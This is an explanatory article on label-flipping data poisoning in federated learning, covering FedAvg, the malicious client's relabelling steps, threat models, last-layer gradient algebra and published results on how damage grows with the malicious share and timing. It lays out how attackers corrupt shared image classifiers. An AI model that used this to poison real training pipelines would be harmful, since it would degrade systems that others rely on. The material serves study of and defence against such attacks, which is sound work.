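# Label-flipping attacks by malicious clients in federated learning

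## Federated training and what a label-flipping client does

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the updated parameters, which a central server combines into a shared model. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues note in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that Google uses the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

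Because the server never sees the training data, it cannot check the labels. A label-flipping attack exploits this. The attacker controls one or more clients, gives some of their training examples false labels (a picture of a dog becomes a "cat") and then lets those clients train as normal. Their updates affect the shared classifier, which may begin to mistake dogs for cats. Researchers first studied label flipping in centralized training, according to *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023). In that setting, whoever assembled the dataset could inspect it.

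### One round of training

The standard procedure comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They called it Federated Averaging, usually shortened to FedAvg. Training proceeds in rounds, and round *t* runs as follows:

1. The server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends them the current model parameters $w_t$.
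2. Each selected client *k* trains the model on its $n_k$ local examples by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes how the loss (a measure of prediction error) changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over all its batches, for a fixed number of passes through the data.
3. The client returns its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$ or, equivalently, its update $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
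4. The server averages the results, weighting each client by the size of its dataset:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

When the server weights each client's model by its number of examples, a client that holds 600 of the 3,000 examples in a round contributes a fifth of the new model. Some experiments weight the clients equally instead. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, had 50 clients, selected five per round for 200 rounds, and took the unweighted mean of the five models.

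McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to classify digits, using a different small dataset for each network, and then averaged each pair's parameters. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this shared starting point, and every client begins each round from the same parameters $w_t$. A malicious client also begins from $w_t$, which helps to keep its update close to the honest ones.

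If each client takes one step on all its data, its update is its gradient (the vector of those loss changes) times a negative constant. Much of the theory on these attacks uses this simpler setting and analyses gradients instead of updates.

### The attack as an algorithm

Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, wrote out the malicious client's side line by line. Their shared model generates images instead of classifying them, but the relabelling works the same way for a classifier. The attacker chooses a source class *s*, whose examples will get a false label, a target class *t*, which supplies that label, and a flip probability *p*. The client then does the following:

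1. Copy the model that the server sent, as an honest client would.
2. Go through the local examples. Where the label is *s*, change it to *t* with probability *p*. Leave all other labels alone, and leave every image as it is.
3. Run the usual training code for the usual number of passes.
4. Return the result to the server.

Only the second step departs from honest behaviour. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, define the attack as one in which an arbitrary fraction of a malicious client's labels is false but the client otherwise follows the training protocol exactly. Their example is a large organisation that trains a spam filter on its users' email. Users who want to weaken the filter can mark spam as "non-spam" without altering any software.

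Shah and Ghosh also test a stronger attack in which the malicious client gives its source-class examples five times the normal weight in the training loss. This weighting changes more than the labels, so the attack falls outside the definition above. With a weight of one, their algorithm is ordinary label flipping.

### The variants in experiments

Researchers flip labels in different ways. Tolpegin and colleagues relabelled one source class as one target class. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, they tried dog to cat, airplane to bird, and automobile to truck. This attacker wants to cause one particular error but keep the model working otherwise, since a general failure would attract attention.

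Other experiments flip every class by a fixed permutation. Peng and colleagues changed each label *c* to 9 − *c*, which swaps 0 with 9 and 4 with 5. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the general rule, *C* − 1 − *c* for an even number *C* of classes, as the existing baseline attack. The attacker applies it once, before training begins. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, instead swapped neighbouring labels, such as 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The choice of rule affects what the model learns, since on CIFAR-10 the first rule labels airplanes as trucks and the second labels them as automobiles.

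Labels can also be wrong at random. To represent clients with poor data, *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) replaced 50% or 80% of the labels on 30% of clients, drawing each new label uniformly from the wrong classes. It separately tested a flip from class 1 to class 0 as an attack. Separating the two makes sense because random errors spread pictures of dogs across nine wrong classes, while a deliberate flip always assigns the same wrong class.

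An attacker can apply any of these rules to only part of the data. Rahman and colleagues had malicious clients flip 50% or 25% of their examples, randomly reselected each round. Peng and colleagues raised the flip probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They also tried a dynamic flip, which changes a label to whichever one the current shared model rates least probable and so requires the attacker to query the model.

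These differences make it risky to compare papers by the malicious fraction alone, that is, by the share δ of clients that flip labels. Suppose 50 clients divide the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 equally, each with the same mix of classes, and δ is 10%. The five malicious clients then hold 5,000 images, and the number of false labels depends on the rule:

| What the malicious clients do | False labels | Share of all labels |
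|---|---|---|
| Flip one source class to one target class | 500 | 1% |
| Permute all classes, on 25% of their examples | 1,250 | 2.5% |
| Give random wrong labels to 50% of their examples | 2,500 | 5% |
| Permute all classes, on all their examples | 5,000 | 10% |

The attack in the first row is less mild than it looks because all 500 false labels are on images from one class. If that class is dogs, a tenth of the dog pictures in the federation are now labeled "cat".

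### What the attacker needs

The usual threat model assumes an honest server that combines clients' updates as agreed and sees nobody's data. Tolpegin and colleagues assume that each malicious client can change only the training data on its own device. It cannot access other clients' data or change the training code, the loss function or the server's averaging. The attacker may have added their own devices, taken over other people's, or bribed the owners. They need not know what kind of network the clients are training or how the data are distributed across the federation.

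Shah and Ghosh assume their attacker knows slightly more (the network's architecture, the loss and the set of labels) because, they argue, these are public in any practical deployment. The attacker still doesn't need to know anything about the other clients. To work together, several malicious clients need only agree beforehand which class to flip, what to flip it to, and how often.

Label flipping is a weak attack, but it became a standard test partly because it is convenient. It takes little time or energy, a non-expert can carry it out, and a researcher can simulate it with only a relabelled copy of a public dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue that to send the server arbitrary numbers, an attacker must break into each device and keep malicious code working as the app changes, while poisoning the data requires neither. They estimate that an attacker could reach up to about 0.1%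 of clients in a large real deployment by poisoning data, compared with about 0.01% by breaking into devices.

Both figures are rough estimates based on surveys and discussions with practitioners, and they are far below the 10% to 40% common in label-flipping experiments. The same authors point out that a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. High values of δ are easier to imagine in a small consortium, where one bad member out of ten is 10%.

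The restriction to labels also limits how much harm any one client can do, because the update still comes from real training on some dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(*x*, *y*), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No choice of poisoned data can make that gradient 1,000, but an attacker who writes the update directly can send any number. Peng and colleagues proved a similar limit for softmax regression, a simple linear classifier, where false labels can move a client's gradient only a bounded distance from the honest average.

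The main difference between label flipping and attacks with crafted updates is that label flipping changes the training labels, while in a crafted-update attack the attacker edits the update itself, for instance by reversing its sign or multiplying it by ten. Triggered backdoors have a different aim, which is to make the model give a chosen answer when an input contains a particular pattern, such as a few altered pixels, and behave normally otherwise. Label flipping needs no trigger and causes errors on unaltered inputs.

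### Measuring the damage

Three measures recur. Overall accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model classifies correctly. Source-class recall is the share of source-class test examples that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked test examples that receive the attacker's label.

Overall accuracy alone can hide a very successful attack on one class. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images of dogs. Suppose that after a dog-to-cat attack, the model classifies 600 of them correctly, 300 as cats and 100 as other classes. Source-class recall is then 60% and the attack success rate is 30%. If recall was 75% before the attack and the other nine classes are unaffected, overall accuracy has dropped by only 1.5 points. Even if the model misclassified every dog, overall accuracy would drop by at most ten points.

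The attack success rate should be compared with the error rate of a model trained without attackers, because some classes are easy to confuse anyway. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, such a model misclassified 200 test dogs as cats, but only 16 airplanes as birds. In the invented case, then, the attacker would have caused perhaps a third of the 300 errors.

The definition of success rate also depends on the variant. For a flip from one class to another, only test examples from the source class count. For a permutation, Rahman and colleagues count every test example and measure how often the prediction equals the swapped label. Success rates under the two definitions are therefore not comparable.

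### How experimenters spread data over clients

The simplest way to divide a dataset among clients is at random, which gives them all roughly the same class proportions. This is called an IID (independent and identically distributed) split, which McMahan and colleagues define as one where a client's local loss equals, on average, the loss on the whole dataset. Real clients' data are usually non-IID. A phone, for example, holds one person's photographs, and its local loss can be a very poor estimate of the loss on other clients' data.

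To simulate non-IID data, most researchers draw proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of shares that add up to one. One parameter, α, sets how uneven the shares are. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used it to draw the class mix of 100 clients, each with 500 CIFAR-10 images. All clients approach the same mix as α grows very large, and each ends up with a single class as α approaches zero.

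Other experimenters divide each class among the clients separately. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five clients, in which the draw for one class is 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3%. If the class has 5,000 images, client 2 receives 2,600 and client 5 receives 150. The next class gets a fresh draw, perhaps 40%, 5%, 30%, 5% and 20%, which for a class of the same size would give client 2 250 images and client 5 1,000. After ten such draws, each client has a different mix of classes.

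Dividing the data by class also gives clients datasets of different sizes. With 20 clients on CIFAR-10, Rahman and colleagues got datasets of 1,244 to 4,835 images at α = 1, and of 143 to 10,704 at α = 0.1. If all clients take part and the server weights them by dataset size, the largest client at α = 0.1 contributes about 21% of the average and the smallest about 0.3%. One malicious client in 20 is δ = 5% whether it is the largest or the smallest, although its weight differs by a factor of about 75. Rahman and colleagues weight clients equally in most of their experiments, which removes this difference.

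Nguyen and colleagues report that published values of α range from 0.01 to 10,000. They warn that a fixed α mostly varies the class proportions. It leaves out much else about real clients, such as the few with enormous datasets and the many that drop in and out of training, so simulated training tends to look smoother and more accurate than real training.

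## How flipped labels change an update and the shared model

A malicious client runs the same training code on the same kind of images as everyone else, so any distinctive difference in its update must come from the labels. A neural network's training calculation uses the label only at the end, when the loss is computed. A little algebra therefore shows how a flipped label changes an update and roughly where the shared model ends up.

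### The gradient of the last layer

Most of a classifier's layers turn an image into a list of numbers, the activations *a*, which describe its features. The last layer has one output neuron per class. Neuron *i* multiplies the activations by its own weights $w_i$ and adds a constant $b_i$, the bias, to get a score $o_i = w_i \cdot a + b_i$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

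$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. Write $y_i = 1$ for the labelled class and $y_i = 0$ for the others. The loss on one image is then

$$L = -\sum_i y_i \log p_i = -\sum_i y_i\, o_i + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}$$

and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = p_i - y_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,a$$

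*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) calls $p_i - y_i$ the error of neuron *i*. It lies between −1 and 0 for the labelled class and between 0 and 1 for every other class. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a negative error raises the neuron's score for images like the training example, and a positive error lowers it.

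Suppose the shared model sees a picture of a dog and gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, "cat" 0.2 and the other eight classes 0.1 between them. An honest client has labelled the picture "dog" and a malicious one "cat":

| Output neuron | Probability | Error with label "dog" | Error with label "cat" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (source) | 0.7 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +1 |
| Cat (target) | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −1 |
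| Other eight, summed | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

The last column does not depend on the probabilities. Both clients start the round from the same model, so they compute the same probabilities and activations, and subtracting one gradient from the other leaves only the difference in labels. On this image, the two clients' gradients have opposite signs for the source neuron and for the target neuron, and are identical for the other eight. Over a client's whole dataset, the difference shrinks in proportion to the source class's share of the data, which is a tenth for an IID client on CIFAR-10.

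### Where the shared model settles

Now let all clients have the same mix of classes and the same weight in the average. Let them all take part in every round, and let each take one gradient step on all its data. Averaging their updates then amounts to one step on a single pooled dataset in which a share δ of the source-class labels is false. For a source-class image, the average error on the source neuron is

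$$(1-\delta)(p_{src} - 1) + \delta\, p_{src} = p_{src} - (1-\delta)$$

The same sum gives $p_{tgt} - \delta$ for the target neuron and $p_i$ for any other. Training stops changing these neurons when the average errors reach zero, at $p_{src} = 1 - \delta$ and $p_{tgt} = \delta$. For example, an untrained ten-class model gives the source class a probability of about 0.1. With δ = 0.2, the average error is −0.7, so training raises the probability. If it overshoots to 0.9, the average error is +0.1 and training lowers the probability again, so it settles at 0.8.

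When the shared model stops changing, honest and malicious clients still have errors of opposite sign. Each honest client has an error of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 on the source neuron, and each malicious client has an error of +0.8, four times as large. These errors cancel only because there are four honest clients for every malicious one.

| Malicious fraction δ | Probability of source class at rest | Honest error | Malicious error | Ratio of sizes |
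|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | +0.95 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.9 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.8 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | +0.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |

A small malicious group therefore does the least harm and stands out the most. The shared model already fits nearly everyone else's labels, so each malicious client's last-layer gradient stays large while the honest clients' gradients shrink. At δ = 0.5 the two groups are symmetric, and the size of their errors no longer distinguishes them. If the malicious clients flip only half of their source-class labels, δ = 0.2 has the same effect on the shared model as δ = 0.1 with full flipping.

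### The threshold at one half

A classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. In the idealized case, that is the source class as long as 1 − δ is larger than δ, so the prediction changes only when more than half the clients are malicious. At δ = 0.4, the model would give dog images a probability of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat. It would be much less confident about dogs but would still classify them all correctly.

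Because the idealized case reduces to ordinary training on partly false labels, results from centralized learning apply to it. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of the threshold in *Label Noise*. When every image clearly belongs to one class, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones if and only if the true label remains the most frequent label for each image. If all the false labels name the same class, that class becomes more frequent than the true one once more than 50% of the labels are wrong. If random errors spread them evenly over nine classes, this doesn't happen until more than 90% are wrong. An attacker who always uses the same false label therefore needs far fewer false labels than one who picks them at random. Their simulations showed both thresholds, at 50% for a two-class problem and at 90% for handwritten digits.

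The threshold falls when images are ambiguous. For example, blurry pictures of a certain kind might be dogs 60% of the time and cats 40% of the time. A model trained on true labels calls them all dogs, which is the most accurate prediction it can make. At δ = 0.2, the malicious clients relabel a fifth of the dogs as cats, so 48% of the pictures are labeled "dog" and 52% "cat", and the model's prediction changes to cat. The threshold for these pictures is one malicious client in six. Zhu and colleagues proved that only errors spread evenly over all the wrong classes are harmless for every possible dataset. Dog-to-cat flips are very uneven because they affect only one class and always give it the same wrong label.

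Experiments show damage even when well under half of the clients are malicious. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022), in *FL-Defender*, divided CIFAR-10 at random among 20 clients, had some of them relabel dogs as cats, and combined the updates with FedAvg. Source-class recall was 63.6% with no malicious clients, 55.2% with two and 44.0% with four. Ambiguous images probably explain part of the drop, since the model missed more than a third of the dogs even without an attack, so many of them must be hard to tell from other animals. The rest may come from differences between real training and the idealized case, but the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

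### What the idealized case leaves out

In the calculation, the probability for each image settles at its own balance. A real network uses one set of parameters for all images, so it can reach all of those balances only if a single optimum suits the pooled data and the network has enough capacity to represent it. A network that is too simple may lose some accuracy on cats, for example, by fitting the false labels on dogs.

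Too much capacity causes a different problem. Because each training image belongs to one client and has one label, a large network can memorize each image's label. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it reproduced the false labels. The paper also proves that this happens in a simple linear model. Early in training, the correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient because they are the majority. As the model fits them, their errors shrink, and the mislabelled examples dominate it instead. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 at several noise levels, with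 accuracy on the mislabelled training images first falling and then rising until the network fitted all of them.

A model that memorizes its training images gives honest clients' dogs a probability near one and malicious clients' dogs a probability near zero, instead of balancing at 1 − δ. Both errors vanish, and the model's prediction for a new picture of a dog depends on which training images it resembles. Zhu and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on noisy CIFAR-10 labels with a linear classifier trained on features already learned by another network. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while the linear classifier's hardly changed. The threshold result thus describes simple models on good features much better than large networks trained end to end, which most federated experiments use.

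If the model memorized a malicious client's false labels, that client's gradient would also stop standing out, because there would be no error left to correct. This did not happen when Jebreel and colleagues tracked gradient sizes throughout training on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with 10% and 30% malicious clients. The gradients of the source and target neurons always remained larger than those of the other neurons.

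In practice, clients also take many more local steps than the one assumed here. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Jebreel and colleagues, each of the 20 clients had about 2,500 images and made three passes over them in batches of 32, or roughly 235 steps per round. With each client's copy of the model training on that client's own labels, an honest copy's probability of "dog" climbs from 0.8 towards one, a malicious copy's falls towards zero, and the errors of both shrink. The server then averages parameters, not probabilities, so the averaged model may not give "dog" a probability of 0.8. The fourfold ratio helps predict which clients will have large last-layer updates, but not the exact size of those updates.

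The server often selects only some of the clients for each round. If it draws five of 50 at random and ten of the 50 are malicious, about 31% of rounds contain no malicious clients, and in about 5% malicious clients are the majority. The balance point therefore moves from round to round, and the final model depends partly on which clients took part in the last few rounds.

### One client, trained twice

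To see how far the predicted pattern survives in a real network, Jebreel and colleagues took a single client from their IID CIFAR-10 experiment. The model was a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. The client first trained it honestly. It then relabelled its cats as dogs and trained again on the same images. Comparing the two updates gave these results:

| Part of the update | Length, honest | Length, flipped | Angle between them |
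|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69° |
| Source and target neurons | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other eight output neurons | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

The angle between two updates is 0° if they point the same way, about 90° if they are unrelated, and up to 180° if they are opposed. The last two rows agree well with the algebra. The honest and flipped updates nearly coincide on the eight other neurons but oppose each other on the source and target neurons, where the flipped update is 2.8 times as long. The angle is 115° rather than 180° presumably because nine tenths of the client's images are not cats. Those images have the same labels in both runs, so they push the two neurons the same way.

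The figure for the whole model probably includes the running statistics of the network's normalization layers, although Jebreel and colleagues do not mention this. They compute a gradient by dividing the change in the parameters by the learning rate, 0.01, so a length of 351,123 means that the average parameter moved by about 1 in a single round. The weights of such a network are normally far smaller than that. The running statistics depend mainly on the images, so they would change almost identically in both runs and make the whole-model angle much smaller than the angle between the trained weights alone.

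The false labels may also have changed the rest of the network, despite the small angle. Between vectors this long, 0.41° corresponds to a distance of about 2,500, compared with about 100 within the output layer. Some of that distance would appear between any two honest runs that shuffled their batches differently, but the comparison can't show how much because it includes no second honest run. It does show that a server that checks only the length and direction of the full update would find almost no difference. Rahman and colleagues likewise point out that rules limiting unusually large updates can miss label flipping, because its updates may be of ordinary size.

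### Why a large model hides the attack

The output layer of a ten-class ResNet-18 has 512 weights and a bias for each class, or 5,130 parameters in total. That is about 0.05% of the model, and the source and target neurons account for only a fifth of those parameters. Any measure that treats all parameters alike therefore gives these two neurons almost no influence.

The attack also becomes harder to recognize further from the output. The last layer passes back the sum of each neuron's error times that neuron's weights, $\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,w_i$. For a flipped image, this sum differs from the honest one by $w_{src} - w_{tgt}$, so a difference confined to two neurons in the last layer affects the error signal for every activation in the layer before it. If the network recognizes dogs and cats by similar features, their weights are also similar and the difference may be small. Each earlier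 layer mixes the signal further with contributions from the correctly labelled images.

Early layers also have less to do with classes, because they mostly detect general features such as edges and textures, which are as useful for a dog labelled "cat" as for one labelled "dog". *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) found that the later layers of a network were much more sensitive to false labels than the earlier ones, which were quite robust. *PLayer-FL* (2025) found a similar pattern among honest clients with uneven data. After one pass of training, their early layers responded to the same inputs in similar ways, while their later layers had grown increasingly different. The layers in which a malicious client stands out are therefore also the ones in which honest clients differ most, which becomes a serious difficulty when class shares vary.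 Jebreel and colleagues add that most parameters in large networks are redundant and make an update larger without carrying any information about the attack.

One study illustrated the effect of model size by plotting clients' updates along the two directions in which the updates varied most. For a network of about 22,000 parameters trained on handwritten digits, the 30 malicious updates among 100 formed a separate group even when the plot used the whole update. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the six malicious updates among 20 could not be distinguished from the others until the plot was restricted to the output layer or to the source and target neurons. The datasets also differed, so size may not be the only cause.

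However, last-layer gradients do not always clearly separate malicious clients from honest ones. In another experiment with ResNet-18 and IID data, Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer measured the length of each client's last-layer gradient and its angle from the average of all 20. The four malicious clients looked much like the rest. They separated only after the gradients were projected onto their two main directions of variation, which removed most of what the eight unaffected neurons contributed. *LFighter*, a defence that Jebreel and colleagues published later (2024), discards those neurons altogether and clusters clients by the two output neurons with the largest gradients.

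## How damage grows with the share and timing of malicious clients

Real networks fail well before half the clients are malicious, which is when the idealized calculation predicts the first errors on images that clearly belong to one class. In experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, the shared model recognized fewer images of the attacked class when 4% of clients were malicious, and when dogs were the attacked class, it recognized none of them at 40%.

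### Recall at each malicious fraction

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey images of clothing in ten classes. Tolpegin and colleagues divided each training set at random among 50 clients, so that a CIFAR-10 client held about 1,000 images, some 100 of them dogs. In each of 200 rounds, the server drew five clients, and each made one pass through its data. The malicious clients relabelled every image of the source class. The researchers ran each setting ten times, with a new random choice of malicious clients, and averaged the results. For one class pair from each dataset, the model lost this many percentage points of source-class recall:

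| Malicious fraction δ | Malicious clients of 50 | Dog to cat (CIFAR-10) | Coat to shirt (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4% | 2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 5 | 7.9 | 16.0 |
| 20% | 10 | 25.4 | 29.2 |
| 30% | 15 | 49.5 | 28.7 |
| 40% | 20 | 69.2 | 37.1 |
| 50% | 25 | 69.2 | 58.9 |

At δ = 30%, the model still recognized 19.7% of dogs, which implies a recall of 69.2% without an attack. At δ = 40%, recall fell to zero. The 20 malicious clients caused this drop with about 2,000 false labels, or 4% of all labels in the federation.

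Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Misclassifying every dog image should have lowered it by 6.9 points, so gains on other classes must have offset about three of those points. Most of the gain was probably on cats, because a model that never predicts "dog" no longer mistakes cats for dogs. Class-by-class results at δ = 10% fit this explanation, with recall rising by 3.0 points for cats and hardly changing for the other eight classes.

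The individual figures are rough. The loss for coats was slightly smaller at 30% than at 20%, presumably because of noise. The paper also reports the loss for coats at δ = 10% as about 20 points in the running text, 16 in the results by malicious fraction, and 9.96 in the class-by-class comparison. The loss also depends on which classes are chosen, ranging from 2 to 16 points across six class pairs at δ = 10%.

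### Why recall collapses before one half

Tolpegin and colleagues do not compare their results with a theoretical threshold, so explanations of the early collapse are inferences, though arithmetic rules out some of them.

One candidate is the ambiguous images, which lower the threshold. If pictures of a certain kind show a dog with probability *q* and otherwise a cat, the best prediction for them changes to "cat" once (1 − δ)*q* drops below one half, which happens when

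$$q < \frac{1}{2(1-\delta)}$$

At δ = 10% the limit is 0.56, and a loss of eight points is plausible because some dogs in CIFAR-10 are hard to tell from cats. At δ = 40% the limit is 0.83. Ambiguity alone could bring recall to zero only if no dog in the test set were more than 83% certain to be a dog, and many are much clearer than that.

Chance in the selection of clients might also matter. A round with three malicious clients out of five has a malicious majority even if most of the 50 clients are honest. If *M* of the 50 are malicious, the probability that a round of five contains exactly *j* of them is

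$$P(j) = \frac{\binom{M}{j}\binom{50-M}{5-j}}{\binom{50}{5}}$$

For δ = 10%, there are 2,118,760 ways to choose five clients from 50, and 1,221,759 of them include none of the five malicious clients. The chance of at least one is therefore 1 − 0.577, or about 0.42. The same formula gives the other entries:

| δ | At least one malicious client in a round | Malicious majority in a round |
|---|---|---|
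| 2% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4% | 0.19 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.50 |

These odds are too low to explain the collapse in dog recall. If recall fell to zero only when the last round had a malicious majority, the average loss at δ = 30% would be about 0.15 × 69, or ten points, but the measured loss was 49.5. At δ = 40%, average recall was zero, so all ten runs ended at zero, and the chance that all ten ended on a malicious majority is less than one in 100,000. A malicious minority in a round must therefore be able to do a lot of damage, at least when earlier rounds have already lowered recall.

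Local training may be the reason. A malicious client that relabels all its dogs has no images labeled "dog", so every image it trains on lowers the dog neuron's score. An honest client can't raise that score as freely, because about 900 of its 1,000 images show something else. With a single gradient step per round, these pushes still balance at 1 − δ. Over a full pass through the data, the malicious copy may move further than the honest ones and pull the average with it. The network may also learn poorer features for dogs when it trains all its layers on partly false labels, which could be why the ResNet-50 of Zhu and colleagues lost accuracy too. We can't tell from the published figures which of these two explanations is right.

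### The last rounds matter most

An attacker may be present for only part of the training. Tolpegin and colleagues tested two such cases, one with malicious clients only before round 75 and the other with them only from round 75 on. They chose round 75 because the model's accuracy was improving more slowly by then.

Early poisoning did almost no lasting harm. Source-class recall dropped while the malicious clients took part but recovered soon after they left, and the final model performed about as well as one trained without an attack. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to reach that level.

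The effects of late poisoning did not last either, but the model had less time to recover. Recall fell sharply after rounds with many malicious clients and returned to normal after rounds with few. It could fall by 40 to 60 points when the number of malicious clients rose by three or four from one round to the next, and rise by as much when the number fell by four. In the plotted CIFAR-10 run, recall ended about ten points below that of an unattacked model.

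Recovery is probably so quick partly because honest clients strongly correct the last layer. If poisoned rounds have lowered the model's probability of "dog" to 0.2, an honest client's error on the dog neuron is −0.8 for each dog image, instead of the usual value much closer to zero. The next honest updates therefore raise the neuron's output sharply. False labels affect the earlier layers less, so those layers probably still produce features that separate dogs from cats, and the network has little to relearn.

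Much of the final result thus depends on who happens to take part in the last round. At δ = 10%, Tolpegin and colleagues separated the runs that ended with at least one malicious client from those that ended with none:

| Class pair | Final recall, malicious client in last round | Final recall, none in last round |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat | 57.5% | 73.1% |
| Average of three CIFAR-10 pairs | 69.6% | 81.7% |
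| Coat to shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Average of three Fashion-MNIST pairs | 61.9% | 86.3% |

The average difference is 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on Fashion-MNIST. At this malicious fraction, 83% of the rounds that include a malicious client include exactly one, so most of these losses come from one client with a fifth of the weight in a single round. When the last round had no malicious clients, dog recall was at least as high as the 69.2% recall of a model that had never been attacked, even though about two in five rounds had included a malicious client.

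This dependence on the last round could also account for the conflicting figures for coats. A run at δ = 10% has a 42% chance of ending on a round with a malicious client, and its final recall is then 38 points lower. The two recall figures and these odds imply an average loss of about 13 points, but averages over ten runs would vary with a standard deviation of about six points, so chance alone could well produce losses of 10 and 16 points in two sets of ten runs. However, the class-by-class comparison reports a standard deviation of at most 1.45 points, which is far too small if final recall can differ by 38 points between runs.

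*Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) later found a similar pattern with other models. It compared attacks in the middle of training, at the end and throughout, on eight types of model. Flipping labels in the middle generally had little effect, while flipping them at the end or throughout did more damage. A convolutional network suffered most from the attack at the end, and a simple regression model from the attack throughout.

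These results are somewhat reassuring if the server can remove malicious clients, since a few clean rounds seem to undo most of the harm. They are less useful if the server cannot identify those clients, because an attacker who doesn't know which round will be the last can take part in all of them, with no extra work beyond the training that every client does.

### Attackers who are always available

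So far, we have assumed that the server selects malicious clients no more often than honest ones. In practice, it can only choose among the clients that are available. Gboard, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, which excludes many phones during the day. An attacker can leave phones plugged in at all hours so that they make up a larger share of the available clients than of all clients.

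Suppose that malicious clients are always available and each honest client is available a fraction *f* of the time. The malicious share of the available clients is then

$$\frac{\delta}{\delta + (1-\delta)f}$$

With *f* = 0.1, malicious clients make up 53% of the available clients if they are 10% of all clients, but only about 1% if they are 0.1% of all clients.

Tolpegin and colleagues tested what happens when malicious clients take part more often. From round 75 onwards, they gave each place in a round to a malicious client with probability 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. With five malicious clients among the 50, a probability of 0.6 produces a malicious majority in 68% of rounds, and a probability of 0.9 does so in 99%. They ran each setting three times and averaged recall over the last 125 rounds so that the makeup of the final round would not distort the result. When at least 10% of clients were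 malicious, source-class recall could fall by more than 20 points, and it fell furthest at the highest probability.

The number of false labels did not change in these experiments. Five malicious clients hold about 500 of the 5,000 dog images in the training data however often the server selects them, but the shared model trains on those 500 images more often when the server selects these clients more often. The fraction of clients that are malicious is therefore a poor measure of the attack's strength if some clients are available more often than others.

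Below δ = 10%, extra availability made little difference because there were too few malicious clients to fill the five places in each round. Two malicious clients, for example, could fill at most two. The same limit would protect a system that selects thousands of clients per round against a handful of attackers, even if they were always available.

### Deployed systems with many devices

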